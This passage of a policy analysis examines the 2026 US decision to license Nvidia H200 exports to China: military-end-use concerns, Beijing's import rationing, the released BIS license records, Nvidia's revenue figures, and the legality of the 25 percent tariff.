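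The legal definition covers companies that contribute to military-civil fusion as well as those the military owns or controls, so a company on the list does not necessarily make anything for the PLA. Tencent called its inclusion a mistake and said it was not a military company or supplier. Alibaba and Baidu also strongly rejected the label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026) reports that companies threatened to sue and that the Chinese government called the list "discriminatory."

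The listing does not itself block exports. James reported in August that the first deliveries China approved of American-licensed H200s were for Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Commerce Department had therefore licensed sales to at least one company that the Pentagon had publicly described as military.

Both departments may have followed their own rules. The Pentagon can list a company for its links to the defense industry, while BIS asks whether the buyer will use these chips for military purposes. But if the Pentagon is right about what the listed companies contribute to China's armed forces, the BIS test leaves out much of what worried the critics.

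### What more H200s would change

Even if American chips help the PLA, H200 sales matter only if they give it something it would not otherwise have. How much it gains depends on the task.

Large sales would matter most if the PLA adopted a commercial model trained on H200s. For example, Alibaba might train a new version of its Qwen model on the chips, and a military contractor might then adapt it for intelligence analysis. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 58 days for 2,000 chips. The H200 has the same raw processing speed, so 100,000 of them, the most any one company could buy, could do the same work in about 28 hours if they worked together perfectly. In practice, a company with that many chips would use them to train a much larger model or run far more experiments.

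The PLA would then get a better model sooner. By the rough calculation in the discussion of America's lead, doubling China's compute might advance its models by only two or three months. Military users would also need time to test a new model and fit it into their systems. Cheung and Lau describe PLA researchers who worried about DeepSeek's unstable answers, including overly aggressive choices of targets. If testing takes a year, getting the model two months earlier would still help, but it is unlikely to decide a war.

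Weapons engineers can use computer simulations to estimate how air flows around a missile or how visible an aircraft is to radar. These simulations can require from a handful to several hundred chips, and the PLA and its suppliers have been obtaining that many without licensed sales.

McFaul and Bresnick found that a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to help model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. An institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University, a blacklisted school that researches missiles and military aircraft, bought computing services in April 2026 for structural and airflow simulations. The contract required at least 24 A100s and cost 375,000 yuan (about $53,000), according to Baptista's (2026) *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

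The largest contract in WireScreen's study, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-node computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. Even if each node had eight advanced chips, the cluster would contain 3,792 chips, less than half a percent of the 890,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS estimated the cap allowed.

The H200 would speed up some simulations, but its total processing performance (TPP) is a poor guide to how much. Physical simulations often need 64-bit numbers to keep rounding errors small. Nvidia's datasheet lists a peak of 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H200, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed. That is still more than three times the A100's 64-bit speed, so a laboratory with 300 H200s could test more designs in the same time. The chips would seldom make new kinds of work possible. China developed and tested nuclear weapons between 1964 and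 1996 with far weaker computers.

The H200 is designed for data centers and uses far too much power for a small drone. Small drones carry much smaller chips, which the January rule does not cover. PLA researchers want compact AI models that can run on such chips when an enemy jams communications, and some consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles.

The H200 could still help engineers prepare the drone's software on the ground. Michael Deng, an analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs*, said that one server with eight H200s would be enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations, and that the work would go much faster than on Chinese chips. If eight chips are enough, critics can point out that BIS would have to stop almost every leak to deny the PLA this capability, and defenders can answer that the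 PLA will get them whether or not Nvidia sells hundreds of thousands to Tencent.

### Whether China already had enough chips

Kratsios told Foster in January that China already had chips for work such as designing nuclear weapons. According to The Star, he was also responding to concerns about military logistics. The simulation and drone examples largely support him, and so do Northwestern Polytechnical's purchases. That same month, before any licensed H200s could have arrived, its cybersecurity school arranged to rent two servers with eight H200s each. Each seven-month contract cost about $62,000, a price that would not deter many military laboratories. That works out to roughly $1.50 per chip per hour if the school had the server around the clock.

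In October 2026 the university's management school bought two H200s outright for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), about twice their usual price. American controls may have raised the price, but they did not stop a university on the Entity List from getting the chips. The records Baptista reviewed do not show where the supplier got them. They could have been smuggled or diverted from a licensed shipment, and only diversion would be evidence against the January decision.

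Nvidia went further than Kratsios. A spokesperson told Bloomberg it would be "silly" to think China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when the country had enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare." That figure is hard to reconcile with CNAS's estimate that China would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, unless Nvidia was counting much weaker chips. Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons. McFaul and Bresnick found many tenders that required Chinese technology, but they also found hundreds for advanced American chips. Some PLA units evidently prefer Nvidia's products even though they have alternatives.

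Foster replied to Kratsios that "more is better," and CNAS's estimate of the cap suggests how much more the rule could allow. The PLA would need many chips running all day if it wanted AI to examine every satellite image and intercepted message. A larger legal supply could also help military buyers find chips inside China. WireScreen describes a military logistics force that bought computing time from a commercial provider for about $2.8 million, an arrangement that leaves customs officers "no shipment to interdict." Know-your-customer checks are supposed to stop such rentals on licensed H200s, but they depend on the Chinese provider.

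One weakness in the argument from scale is that China's government can give the PLA first claim on Huawei's chips, and the military purchases that researchers have found would use only a small part of them. If chips are short, civilian companies will probably go without before the PLA does. Most of the extra computing power from H200 sales would then go to those companies, and the PLA would benefit mainly from the better models they built with it.

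The military argument therefore depends heavily on the argument about America's lead in AI. The more the sales improve Chinese models, the more the PLA is likely to benefit, since its units already seek out such models. McFaul and Bresnick concluded that more American compute would "likely strengthen" China's military AI, but acknowledged that they could not measure how much the PLA used American chips.

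A PLA contract for a model trained on licensed H200s would be much stronger evidence than a request for an older DeepSeek model. Researchers do not appear to have found such a contract by early December 2026. It may be too soon, because very few licensed chips had reached mainland China before August, and a company needs months to train and release a model before a military unit can ask for it.

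## Whether the sales keep China dependent on American chips

Few licensed H200s reached mainland China before August because the Chinese government was keeping them out. This matters for the main argument for the sales, which is that Chinese companies would buy American chips, keep needing them, and buy less from Huawei. Supporters have made at least three versions of this argument, and the events of 2026 affect each one differently.

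### Why Washington might want China as a customer

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI at the time of the decision, wanted the sales to take business from Huawei. A chip company has to spend billions of dollars on a design before it sells anything, and it learns from customers' feedback once they use the chip. If Alibaba orders from Nvidia instead, Huawei loses the revenue and the feedback. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made the same point about Nvidia's lost sales in October 2025, when he said that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

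Huang also argues that Nvidia's software makes it hard for Chinese developers to switch to other chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has built over nearly two decades for its own hardware. A team that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code to different tools, find out why parts of it run slowly or give wrong answers, and repeat some of that work whenever its models change. The longer Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, the more code they would have to move. Lutnick put it more bluntly in July 2025, when the chip in question was the H20, telling CNBC that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get addicted to American technology. Kessler's claim that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" is a milder version of the same idea.

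Lutnick's word also implies a threat, since a supplier can cut off an addicted customer. The January rule suits that purpose, because BIS approves sales one application at a time and the administration can change the policy at any time. Kessler left open the possibility of further sales in testimony to Congress on July 14, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), a brief from the think tank where Pottinger works. But a cutoff would stop only future deliveries, and the chips already in China would keep working.

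All of these arguments depend on China buying a lot of chips. A few thousand would take little business from Huawei, and no government would change its behavior to keep them coming. Yet when critics warned that the sales were dangerous, officials and Nvidia often replied that they were small. Kessler spoke in July of "very few shipments," and an Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, stressed in November that BIS had approved only "limited volumes." That is a fair answer to someone who fears that China will catch up, but such small sales cannot also keep China dependent. A defender would have to argue that some quantity in between is large enough to keep Nvidia chips in use in China but too small to close the gap in compute. The 50 percent cap can be read as an attempt to set that quantity.

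### Why the critics expected this to fail

Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it was "pure fantasy" to think Chinese leaders would "cut their losses" and let themselves become addicted to American chips. He cited Xi, who had told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies and in October had called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve semiconductor breakthroughs. Finer also expected China to keep pushing to make its own chips, whatever America sold it.

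Pottinger also said that China had already spent at least four times what Congress appropriated for the American chip industry in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which was roughly $52 billion. His claim is true only if one counts the nearly $70 billion that Beijing had set aside the month before, which brings the total to about $215 billion. The earlier $145 billion alone is less than three times the American amount. Investing either sum gives Beijing a strong reason to protect its chipmakers from imports.

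Pottinger's most specific evidence was an interview with Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Wei promised that China's resolve would not weaken and said the purpose of imports was "to catch up better," and eventually to run alongside the leaders or overtake them. Pottinger considered this authoritative because the association's charter commits it to Marxism-Leninism and Xi Jinping Thought. The charter is thin evidence, since many Chinese organizations have similar language in theirs, and Wei speaks for an industry that benefits from subsidies. But the government's policy over the next ten months looked a lot like what Wei had described.

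Pottinger was attacking an extreme form of the argument, in which China gives up making chips. H200 sales would still have some value to the United States if they delayed Huawei by a year or two, even if Beijing never changed its goal.

Whether the H200 sales could delay Huawei depends on whether it is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. Suppose Chinese companies want a million H200-equivalents in a year and Chinese factories can make 390,000, as CNAS estimated for 2026. Nvidia could then sell 610,000 H200s without displacing any Chinese chips. If it sold the 850,000 that CNAS thought the cap allowed, Chinese chipmakers would lose 240,000 sales, more than half their output. But if Chinese companies wanted 1.5 million, Chinese chipmakers would lose no sales to the 850,000 H200s, although they might have to lower their prices.

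Demand in 2026 was probably closer to the higher figure. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. This unofficial market had very little supply, so the price does not show how many chips companies would have bought at Nvidia's normal price. It does suggest that Huawei was not struggling to find customers. In the short run, the argument that sales would take revenue from Huawei looks weaker than the one about software. It would become stronger if Huawei learned to make many more chips.

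### How Beijing rationed the H200

China had already turned down one American chip, the H20, in 2025. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that November, chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that sizable orders from China had "never materialized." Anyone who expected the H200 to sell freely had to assume that Beijing would accept a much better chip.

The approval did not at first keep China dependent on American chips, as the Chinese customs ban reported in January showed. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, and had approved Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors. None of the chips had shipped, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking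 the purchases to protect its own chip industry and avoid relying on the United States.

Chinese companies were still interested in Nvidia. Their units in places like Malaysia may have been receiving its best chips for almost a year before the Commerce Department's guidance of May 31, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*. Such access would have made importing the H200 less urgent.

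Beijing loosened its ban slightly in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training models, according to AsiaOne's summary of a report in The Information. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licenses that China granted case by case. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough electricity to run them. One of Reuters' sources said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips by early November. Small numbers of other H200s had entered China through intermediaries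 and indirect routes.

Splitting training from inference in this way weakens the software argument. A company that trains a model on H200s and runs it on Huawei's chips has to make the model work with both Nvidia's and Huawei's software, so its engineers do much of the work needed to leave Nvidia while the company is still buying its chips. If the July report is right, Beijing found a way to import American chips for the task where Chinese ones were weakest and still give developers a reason to learn Huawei's software.

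Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing could still intervene. But if they arrive, they will do far more than the H200 has done to keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software, and Washington did not need the January rule to allow their sale. If software dependence is the main goal, it is unclear why the United States should also sell China a stronger chip.

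### What the American licenses allowed

The best evidence about the licenses comes from BIS records, which Mast published on November 19. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The exact number was 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals covered exports from December 2025 through May 2026.

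| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips that the companies asked to export | Records through May |
| 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved | Records through May |
| 579,868 | Nvidia chips that BIS approved | Reported December 2 |
| Under 200,000 | H200s that Beijing might let in | July |
| About 600,000 | H200s held in Hong Kong | Early November |
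| About 10,000 each | H200s that several internet companies had obtained | Early November |
| $2.4 billion | Licensed Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China | Quarter to October 25 |

The lower of the two approval totals, from a post on Investment Watch Blog, counts only Nvidia's chips, so the difference of exactly 300,000 is presumably AMD's MI325X. That number seems too high for the 50 percent cap, which would have allowed AMD to export only about 41,000 H200-equivalents, based on CNAS's estimate of its American sales. CNAS may have badly underestimated those sales, or BIS may have approved more than the cap permits. The licenses might also set a maximum that AMD could reach only after selling more chips in the United States.

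BIS authorized 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. Tencent's allowance is twice the maximum that Reuters reported in May and 50% more than the roughly 100,000 that James reported in August. The government's records are a better source than either report. Under the authorization, a single Chinese company could have built a considerably larger cluster than those reports suggested.

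All four of these companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. They account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total, and McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China. However, the records show only what BIS approved, and the Pentagon added some of the companies to the list after BIS had cleared their licenses. Mast was concerned about smaller firms. Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, the two companies whose empty offices The New York Times had described, and the committee said that every application had listed the risk of diversion as "low."

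Meeks said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny." The financial analyst Stacy Rasgon replied that it had approved about one chip in four, which did not sound "willy nilly" to him. BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested, or 26 percent, but that share is weak evidence of scrutiny. An exporter that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and BIS may not yet have decided some of the applications for the other chips.

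The Information reported the same week that Kessler had pushed for faster approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this push sometimes overrode other agencies' objections. BIS answered that its decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies," which does not contradict the report, because officials can consult an agency and then overrule it. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year. Kessler's haste may have affected the quality of the reviews, but it did little to get chips into China. As of May 11, the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped."

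### Why $2.4 billion does not fit 600,000 chips

In November, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's August forecast for that quarter had assumed no revenue from China for data-center computing products, so Beijing evidently let in more chips than the company had counted on. Even so, the sales made up only about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter.

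Nvidia does not publish a price for the H200, but it can be roughly estimated. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) reports that a Chinese university bought two H200s on October 21 for 437,350 yuan each, or about $61,500. The buyer appears to be Northwestern Polytechnical, which paid about double the usual price. If so, the usual price would be around $30,000.

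| Price per chip | H200s that $2.4 billion would buy | Cost of 600,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, the approximate usual price | 80,000 | $18 billion |
| $61,500, the price the university paid | 39,000 | $37 billion |
| $4,000, the price needed to make the two figures match | 600,000 | $2.4 billion |

Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales fits the reported deliveries to the mainland quite well. Eight companies buying 10,000 chips each at $30,000 per chip would have paid that amount, and Reuters wrote of "several" companies. But the total is too low to cover the 600,000 chips that two people told Reuters were in Hong Kong. Nvidia would have had to sell those for $4,000 each, less than a seventh of the usual price.

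Nvidia's total sales in China that quarter were also too small to include the rest of the stockpile. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 percent of the company's revenue, or $11 billion for all products, while 600,000 H200s at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion. The chips are also unlikely to have been sold in an earlier quarter. Kessler told Congress in mid-July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, so nearly all of the stockpile would have had to arrive in the following four months.

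Nvidia may have had the chips in Hong Kong but not yet sold them. Companies generally record a sale when the buyer takes control of the goods, and Nvidia might have moved chips close to its customers while it waited for Beijing. It had about 700,000 in stock in January, enough to do this without making more. But Nvidia said it had sent "limited shipments," which would be an odd description of 600,000 chips. Some of the chips could also have come through smugglers or middlemen, although a smuggler would have little reason to leave so many in a warehouse.

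A simpler explanation is that Reuters' sources were describing the number of H200s the United States had approved, which was 579,868. Someone who knew that BIS had licensed nearly 600,000 chips, and that Beijing's rules required most of them to stay in Hong Kong, might have said that 600,000 were there. This is a guess, and two people did tell Reuters about a physical stockpile. But Nvidia's accounts rule out a stockpile of that size unless most of the chips were unsold or came from someone other than Nvidia.

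If Chinese companies had only about 80,000 licensed H200s, the sales added the equivalent of a fifth of what CNAS estimated China itself would produce in 2026. That is far below the more than threefold increase in new compute that critics had warned the rule could allow. If another 600,000 were already in Hong Kong, Beijing could admit them with a single decision, and BIS would have no practical way to get them back.

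### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

In the same call with investors on November 17, Kress said Nvidia was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China" and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt would be permanent.

Beijing's restrictions are probably a large part of the reason. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told CNBC that sales had been limited because China had not authorized imports. Nvidia also had other customers. According to a translation of its earnings call in *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, Kress said that some customers were renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Given that demand, Nvidia had little reason to hold H200s for Chinese buyers whose government might never allow the imports.

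The timing suggests that politics may also have contributed. Huang had resigned on November 12, after reports about his private life, including an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy. On the morning of the call, Nvidia's board announced a new committee, with independent directors and outside advisers, to oversee national security and export controls. The day before, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, and Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). A company in that position might well decide that $2.4 billion a quarter was not worth the trouble, especially when it was forecasting $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter.

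There is no public sign that the administration ordered the halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a few days later that no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were needed, according to an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If he was speaking for the government, Nvidia had stopped sending the chips without any US decision to use them as leverage.

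### What Beijing's refusal tests

Defenders of the sales can fairly point out that the Chinese government seems to have agreed with them that the H200 could take market share from Huawei. Sacks said in December 2025, before BIS wrote its rule, that Beijing appeared to have understood this plan and was turning the chips down. If American chips posed no threat to China's industry, officials there would have had less reason to withhold them from companies that plainly wanted them. Those companies went without the chips or paid triple the price on the unofficial market. To the extent that this slowed Chinese AI, the United States got some of the benefit of an export ban without imposing one.

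The benefit is fragile because Beijing can end it. Washington decides how long an American ban lasts, but in 2026 the limit on H200s depended largely on how the Chinese government weighed its companies' immediate needs against its long-term plans. Beijing had already relaxed its position once, between January and August.

Pottinger has the better claim to have predicted what happened, since he said that China would not let itself become dependent on Nvidia, and it did not. Beijing allowed a limited number of imports for training and reserved inference for Chinese chips where possible, which also matches Wei's explanation that China would import in order to catch up. Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers addicted assumed that they would decide what to buy, but the government made that decision.

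Pottinger also said that the United States was selling China the chips it needed to surpass America in AI, but Beijing's conduct fits that claim less well. If Beijing had believed that a few hundred thousand H200s would put China ahead, it would probably have taken them in January. It may have thought that the chips were useful but that independence was worth a delay. In that case, Pottinger was right about China's intentions but exaggerated how much the H200 would help it.

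The leverage argument is the weakest. A threat to withhold chips works only on a buyer who expects to receive them, and Beijing was refusing most of them itself. It had good reason to be wary, because Washington's halt and resumption of H20 sales in 2025 had shown Chinese officials how quickly the supply could disappear. Leverage of this kind tends to shrink once the other side notices it. The United States may still have some through other products, such as the graphics cards that Chinese companies ordered in large numbers, but that leverage does not depend on selling the H200.

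The evidence on software is mixed. Chinese companies' orders for those cards show that many of their developers still want Nvidia's tools, as Huang argued, but also that this demand lasted through a year in which relatively few H200s arrived. Beijing's preference for Chinese processors in inference may weaken it, but companies need time to move their software, and a few months of the policy is too short a period to judge by.

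Nobody has yet tested the claim that H200 sales would hurt Huawei. Only about 80,000 licensed chips seem to have reached companies that might otherwise have bought from Huawei, which could probably sell everything it made anyway. A real test would require Beijing to let in several hundred thousand H200s while Chinese factories had chips to spare. The Chinese government controls imports and has strong reasons not to allow that many during a surplus.

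## Whether a security control was traded for money and a trade deal

Some critics said the administration approved the sales for the wrong reasons. In their January 12 letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Gabe Amo's office, Amo and Meeks wrote that a share of the proceeds gave the government a "perverse incentive" to approve more chips than was safe. Two days later, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, Meeks said Trump was making concessions to China to end a trade war, and Cass said business executives had reshaped American policy.

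### How the 25 percent charge works

Members at the hearing did not yet know the details of the 25 percent charge, which Trump set by proclamation a few hours after the hearing ended (Mayer Brown, 2026). Several Democrats attacked a "15% cut," according to the Washington Examiner, but that was the share Trump had demanded from H20 sales in 2025.

CNAS concluded that the proclamation and the January rule together amount to an export fee. An H200 bound for China goes through five steps:

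1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it to the United States. As the law firm Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) explains, a chip that went straight from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial.
3. The importer pays a tariff of 25 percent of the chip's value, or $7,500 on a chip worth $30,000.
4. An American laboratory tests a sample of the shipment.
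5. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its license.

Companies can often reclaim most of the duty on imported goods that they later export, a refund called drawback. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), rules this out. It also exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products and government agencies, so Nvidia pays no duty on an H200 it imports for a data center in Texas.

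The tariff applies to very few chips. One of its two technical bands covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within this band, but the H100 does not because its memory is slower. The other band covers AMD's MI325X.

Pillsbury pointed out a possible way to avoid the duty. Customs law lets companies import goods duty-free for testing if they post a bond and re-export the goods in time, and the proclamation's annex seems to still allow this. The government would collect nothing on H200s imported this way, so customs officials have an obvious reason to refuse the bond.

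### Whether the charge is legal

Trump could not simply charge for export licenses. The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" a license application.

Critics said the 2025 arrangement for the H20 violated both prohibitions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that taking 15 percent of the revenue was surely a tax on exports. Former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the arrangement broke the ban on fees, while a BIS official said the licenses did not list the payment as a condition.

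The H200 tariff appears designed to avoid these problems. Customs officers, instead of BIS, collect the money when a chip enters the country rather than when it leaves. The legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examined whether this works under each of the three laws and found the answer uncertain each time.

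The main doubt under Section 232 is whether the tariff is really about imports. The Supreme Court accepted fees on imports under this law in 1976. But the proclamation exempts nearly every American use, and H200s bound for China enter the United States only because the January rule gives Nvidia no other practical route. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the administration might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs." The dates support that reading. Trump announced the 25 percent share on December 8, 2025, but Lutnick did not send him the finding that is supposed to justify it, that chip imports threatened national security, until December 22. The Commerce Department had been investigating since April, however, so it did not open the inquiry for the H200.

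The scope of the ban on license fees depends on how broadly a judge reads "in connection with." BIS cannot charge for handling applications even on a narrow reading, and a broad reading would also stop the government from using a different law to charge for the same license. No court seems to have interpreted the phrase.

Under the Export Clause, the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on exported goods and on their shipping documents and insurance. The Court allows a fee that pays for a government service, but 25 percent of a chip's value has no clear relation to the cost of reviewing a license. Vivian Dong (2026) adds in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that bringing the chips to America could weaken the government's case. Officials could argue that the H20 was never an American export because it went to China from Taiwan, but the H200 ships from the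 United States.

The critics explain the purpose of the charge better than its defenders do. Defenders can correctly answer that the tariff would not apply to an H200 made in the United States and sold to China, but might apply to a few chips imported for American use. These cases matter little in practice while Nvidia has its H200s made in Taiwan and almost every American buyer is exempt. It is less clear that a court would look past the charge's form, since judges have traditionally given presidents some latitude on tariffs.

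As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have asked a court to strike down the charge. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January, arguing that the 2018 act forbids such payments, but they asked only to see company records. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because if they won, BIS could refuse their licenses. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group and wants someone to sue, listed many others who might have the right to sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies, American customers facing delays and states that lose corporate tax.

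A court victory might also disappoint those who object to the sales on security grounds. If a court struck down the tariff but left the January rule in place, Nvidia would no longer have to pay it, and BIS could keep licensing H200s.

### How much money is involved

The government does not appear to have published how much it has collected from the tariff, but Nvidia's sales allow a rough estimate. The tariff would be $600 million on the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products that the company sold to China in the quarter to October 25.

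H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the previous quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Even if data center revenue had equaled the company's total revenue of $115.8 billion in the following quarter, the sales would have been under $1.2 billion and the tariff under $290 million. The actual amounts were probably far lower, since hardly any chips had shipped by mid-July.

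| Chips | Value | Tariff at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed Hopper sales, quarter to October 25 | $2.4 billion | $600 million |
| H200 sales in the previous quarter, upper limit | $1.2 billion | $290 million |
| All 579,868 Nvidia chips reported as approved, at $30,000 each | $17.4 billion | $4.3 billion |
| CNAS's cap of 850,000 H200s, at $30,000 each | $25.5 billion | $6.4 billion |

The $600 million estimate assumes that every licensed chip was an H200, that the full tariff was paid on each one, and that customs officers valued it at the price the Chinese buyer paid. It could be too high, because any H20s in the total would have been exempt and Nvidia might have declared a lower value at the border. It could also be too low, because the importer owes the tariff when a chip arrives, not when Nvidia sells it. If the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong exist and came through the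 United States, the tariff on them would have raised about $4.5 billion, which should appear in customs receipts.

Federal revenue is around $5 trillion a year, so $600 million is about 0.01 percent of the total. Even the $6.4 billion the government would collect if sales reached the cap would make little difference to the budget. The money also goes to the Treasury, so the BIS officials who review applications gain nothing from approving more.

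Amo and Meeks could reply that even a small sum can appeal to a president who wants to show that he got something for the country. Reason (2025) reported that Trump said of the H20 that if he allowed the sales, he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something," and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called that deal "the model and the beta test" for other industries. These remarks show that the administration wanted the money, but not that it would have refused the sales without it or that BIS approved more chips to raise more.

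BIS's treatment of the H100 would be a better test. The H100 has slower memory, so it is safer to sell than the H200 on security grounds, but it brings in no tariff revenue. If BIS has refused H100s to customers it allowed to buy H200s, the charge of a perverse incentive would be much stronger.

### Whether the chips were a concession to China

Meeks's accusation about the trade talks rests largely on timing. The United States and China agreed to a trade-war truce in late October 2025. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Trump's approval came after his summit with Xi that year, and the licensing arrangement was "negotiated by Washington and Beijing." The United States also eased other measures in the same weeks. On November 10, BIS suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In December, according to Pillsbury, the US Trade Representative found that China's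 chip policies justified new tariffs but put off any increase until June 2027.

However, it is unclear what China gave in return for the H200. It kept the chip out for the first half of 2026, which would be odd if China had bargained for access. Sacks's plan to take business from Huawei is also hard to see as a favor to Beijing. CNAS suggested in January that Beijing was being vague about imports partly to keep leverage for its next summit with Trump, so China may also have been using the chip as a bargaining tool. There is fairly good evidence that Trump softened technology policy to protect the truce, but little evidence that he traded the H200 for anything specific.

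Finer objected to such trades in principle. He told the committee that China had increasingly tried to link technology controls to economic disputes, and that the Biden administration had refused because "such national security necessities were not up for negotiation." One reason to agree with him is that selling one control invites demands for the next. Another is that allies may stop matching American controls if they think Washington will bargain them away. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, had made a similar point about the H20 deal in 2025, warning that it signaled to allies and China that American security principles "are negotiable for the right fee."

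The case for bargaining starts with China's control of critical minerals. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and later suspended the ban. These minerals are used in chips, infrared sensors and ammunition. The United States may have little else to offer that China wants as much as looser export controls. Finer himself noted that Chinese officials had moved the controls to the top of their list of grievances, alongside Taiwan. Reducing America's dependence on Chinese minerals, as he recommended, would take years, because new mines and refineries are slow to build. Since weapons makers need these minerals, trading chips for them would exchange one security interest for another, unlike trading chips for soybean orders. Old chips will also be worth less in a negotiation each year.

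The weakness of such a trade is that China could reimpose its ban in a day, but the United States could not recover chips it had already delivered. A careful negotiator would release the chips in small batches for as long as the minerals kept coming. The January rule would allow that, but it does not mention minerals.

### What Trump and Xi settled in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19 without resolving the dispute over chips. The first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce to January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

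During the September visit, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls." White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies flow abroad and that Trump's controls were the most rigorous in modern history. The Biden administration did allow sales of weaker Nvidia chips, but that does not answer Schumer's point about negotiating over the controls.

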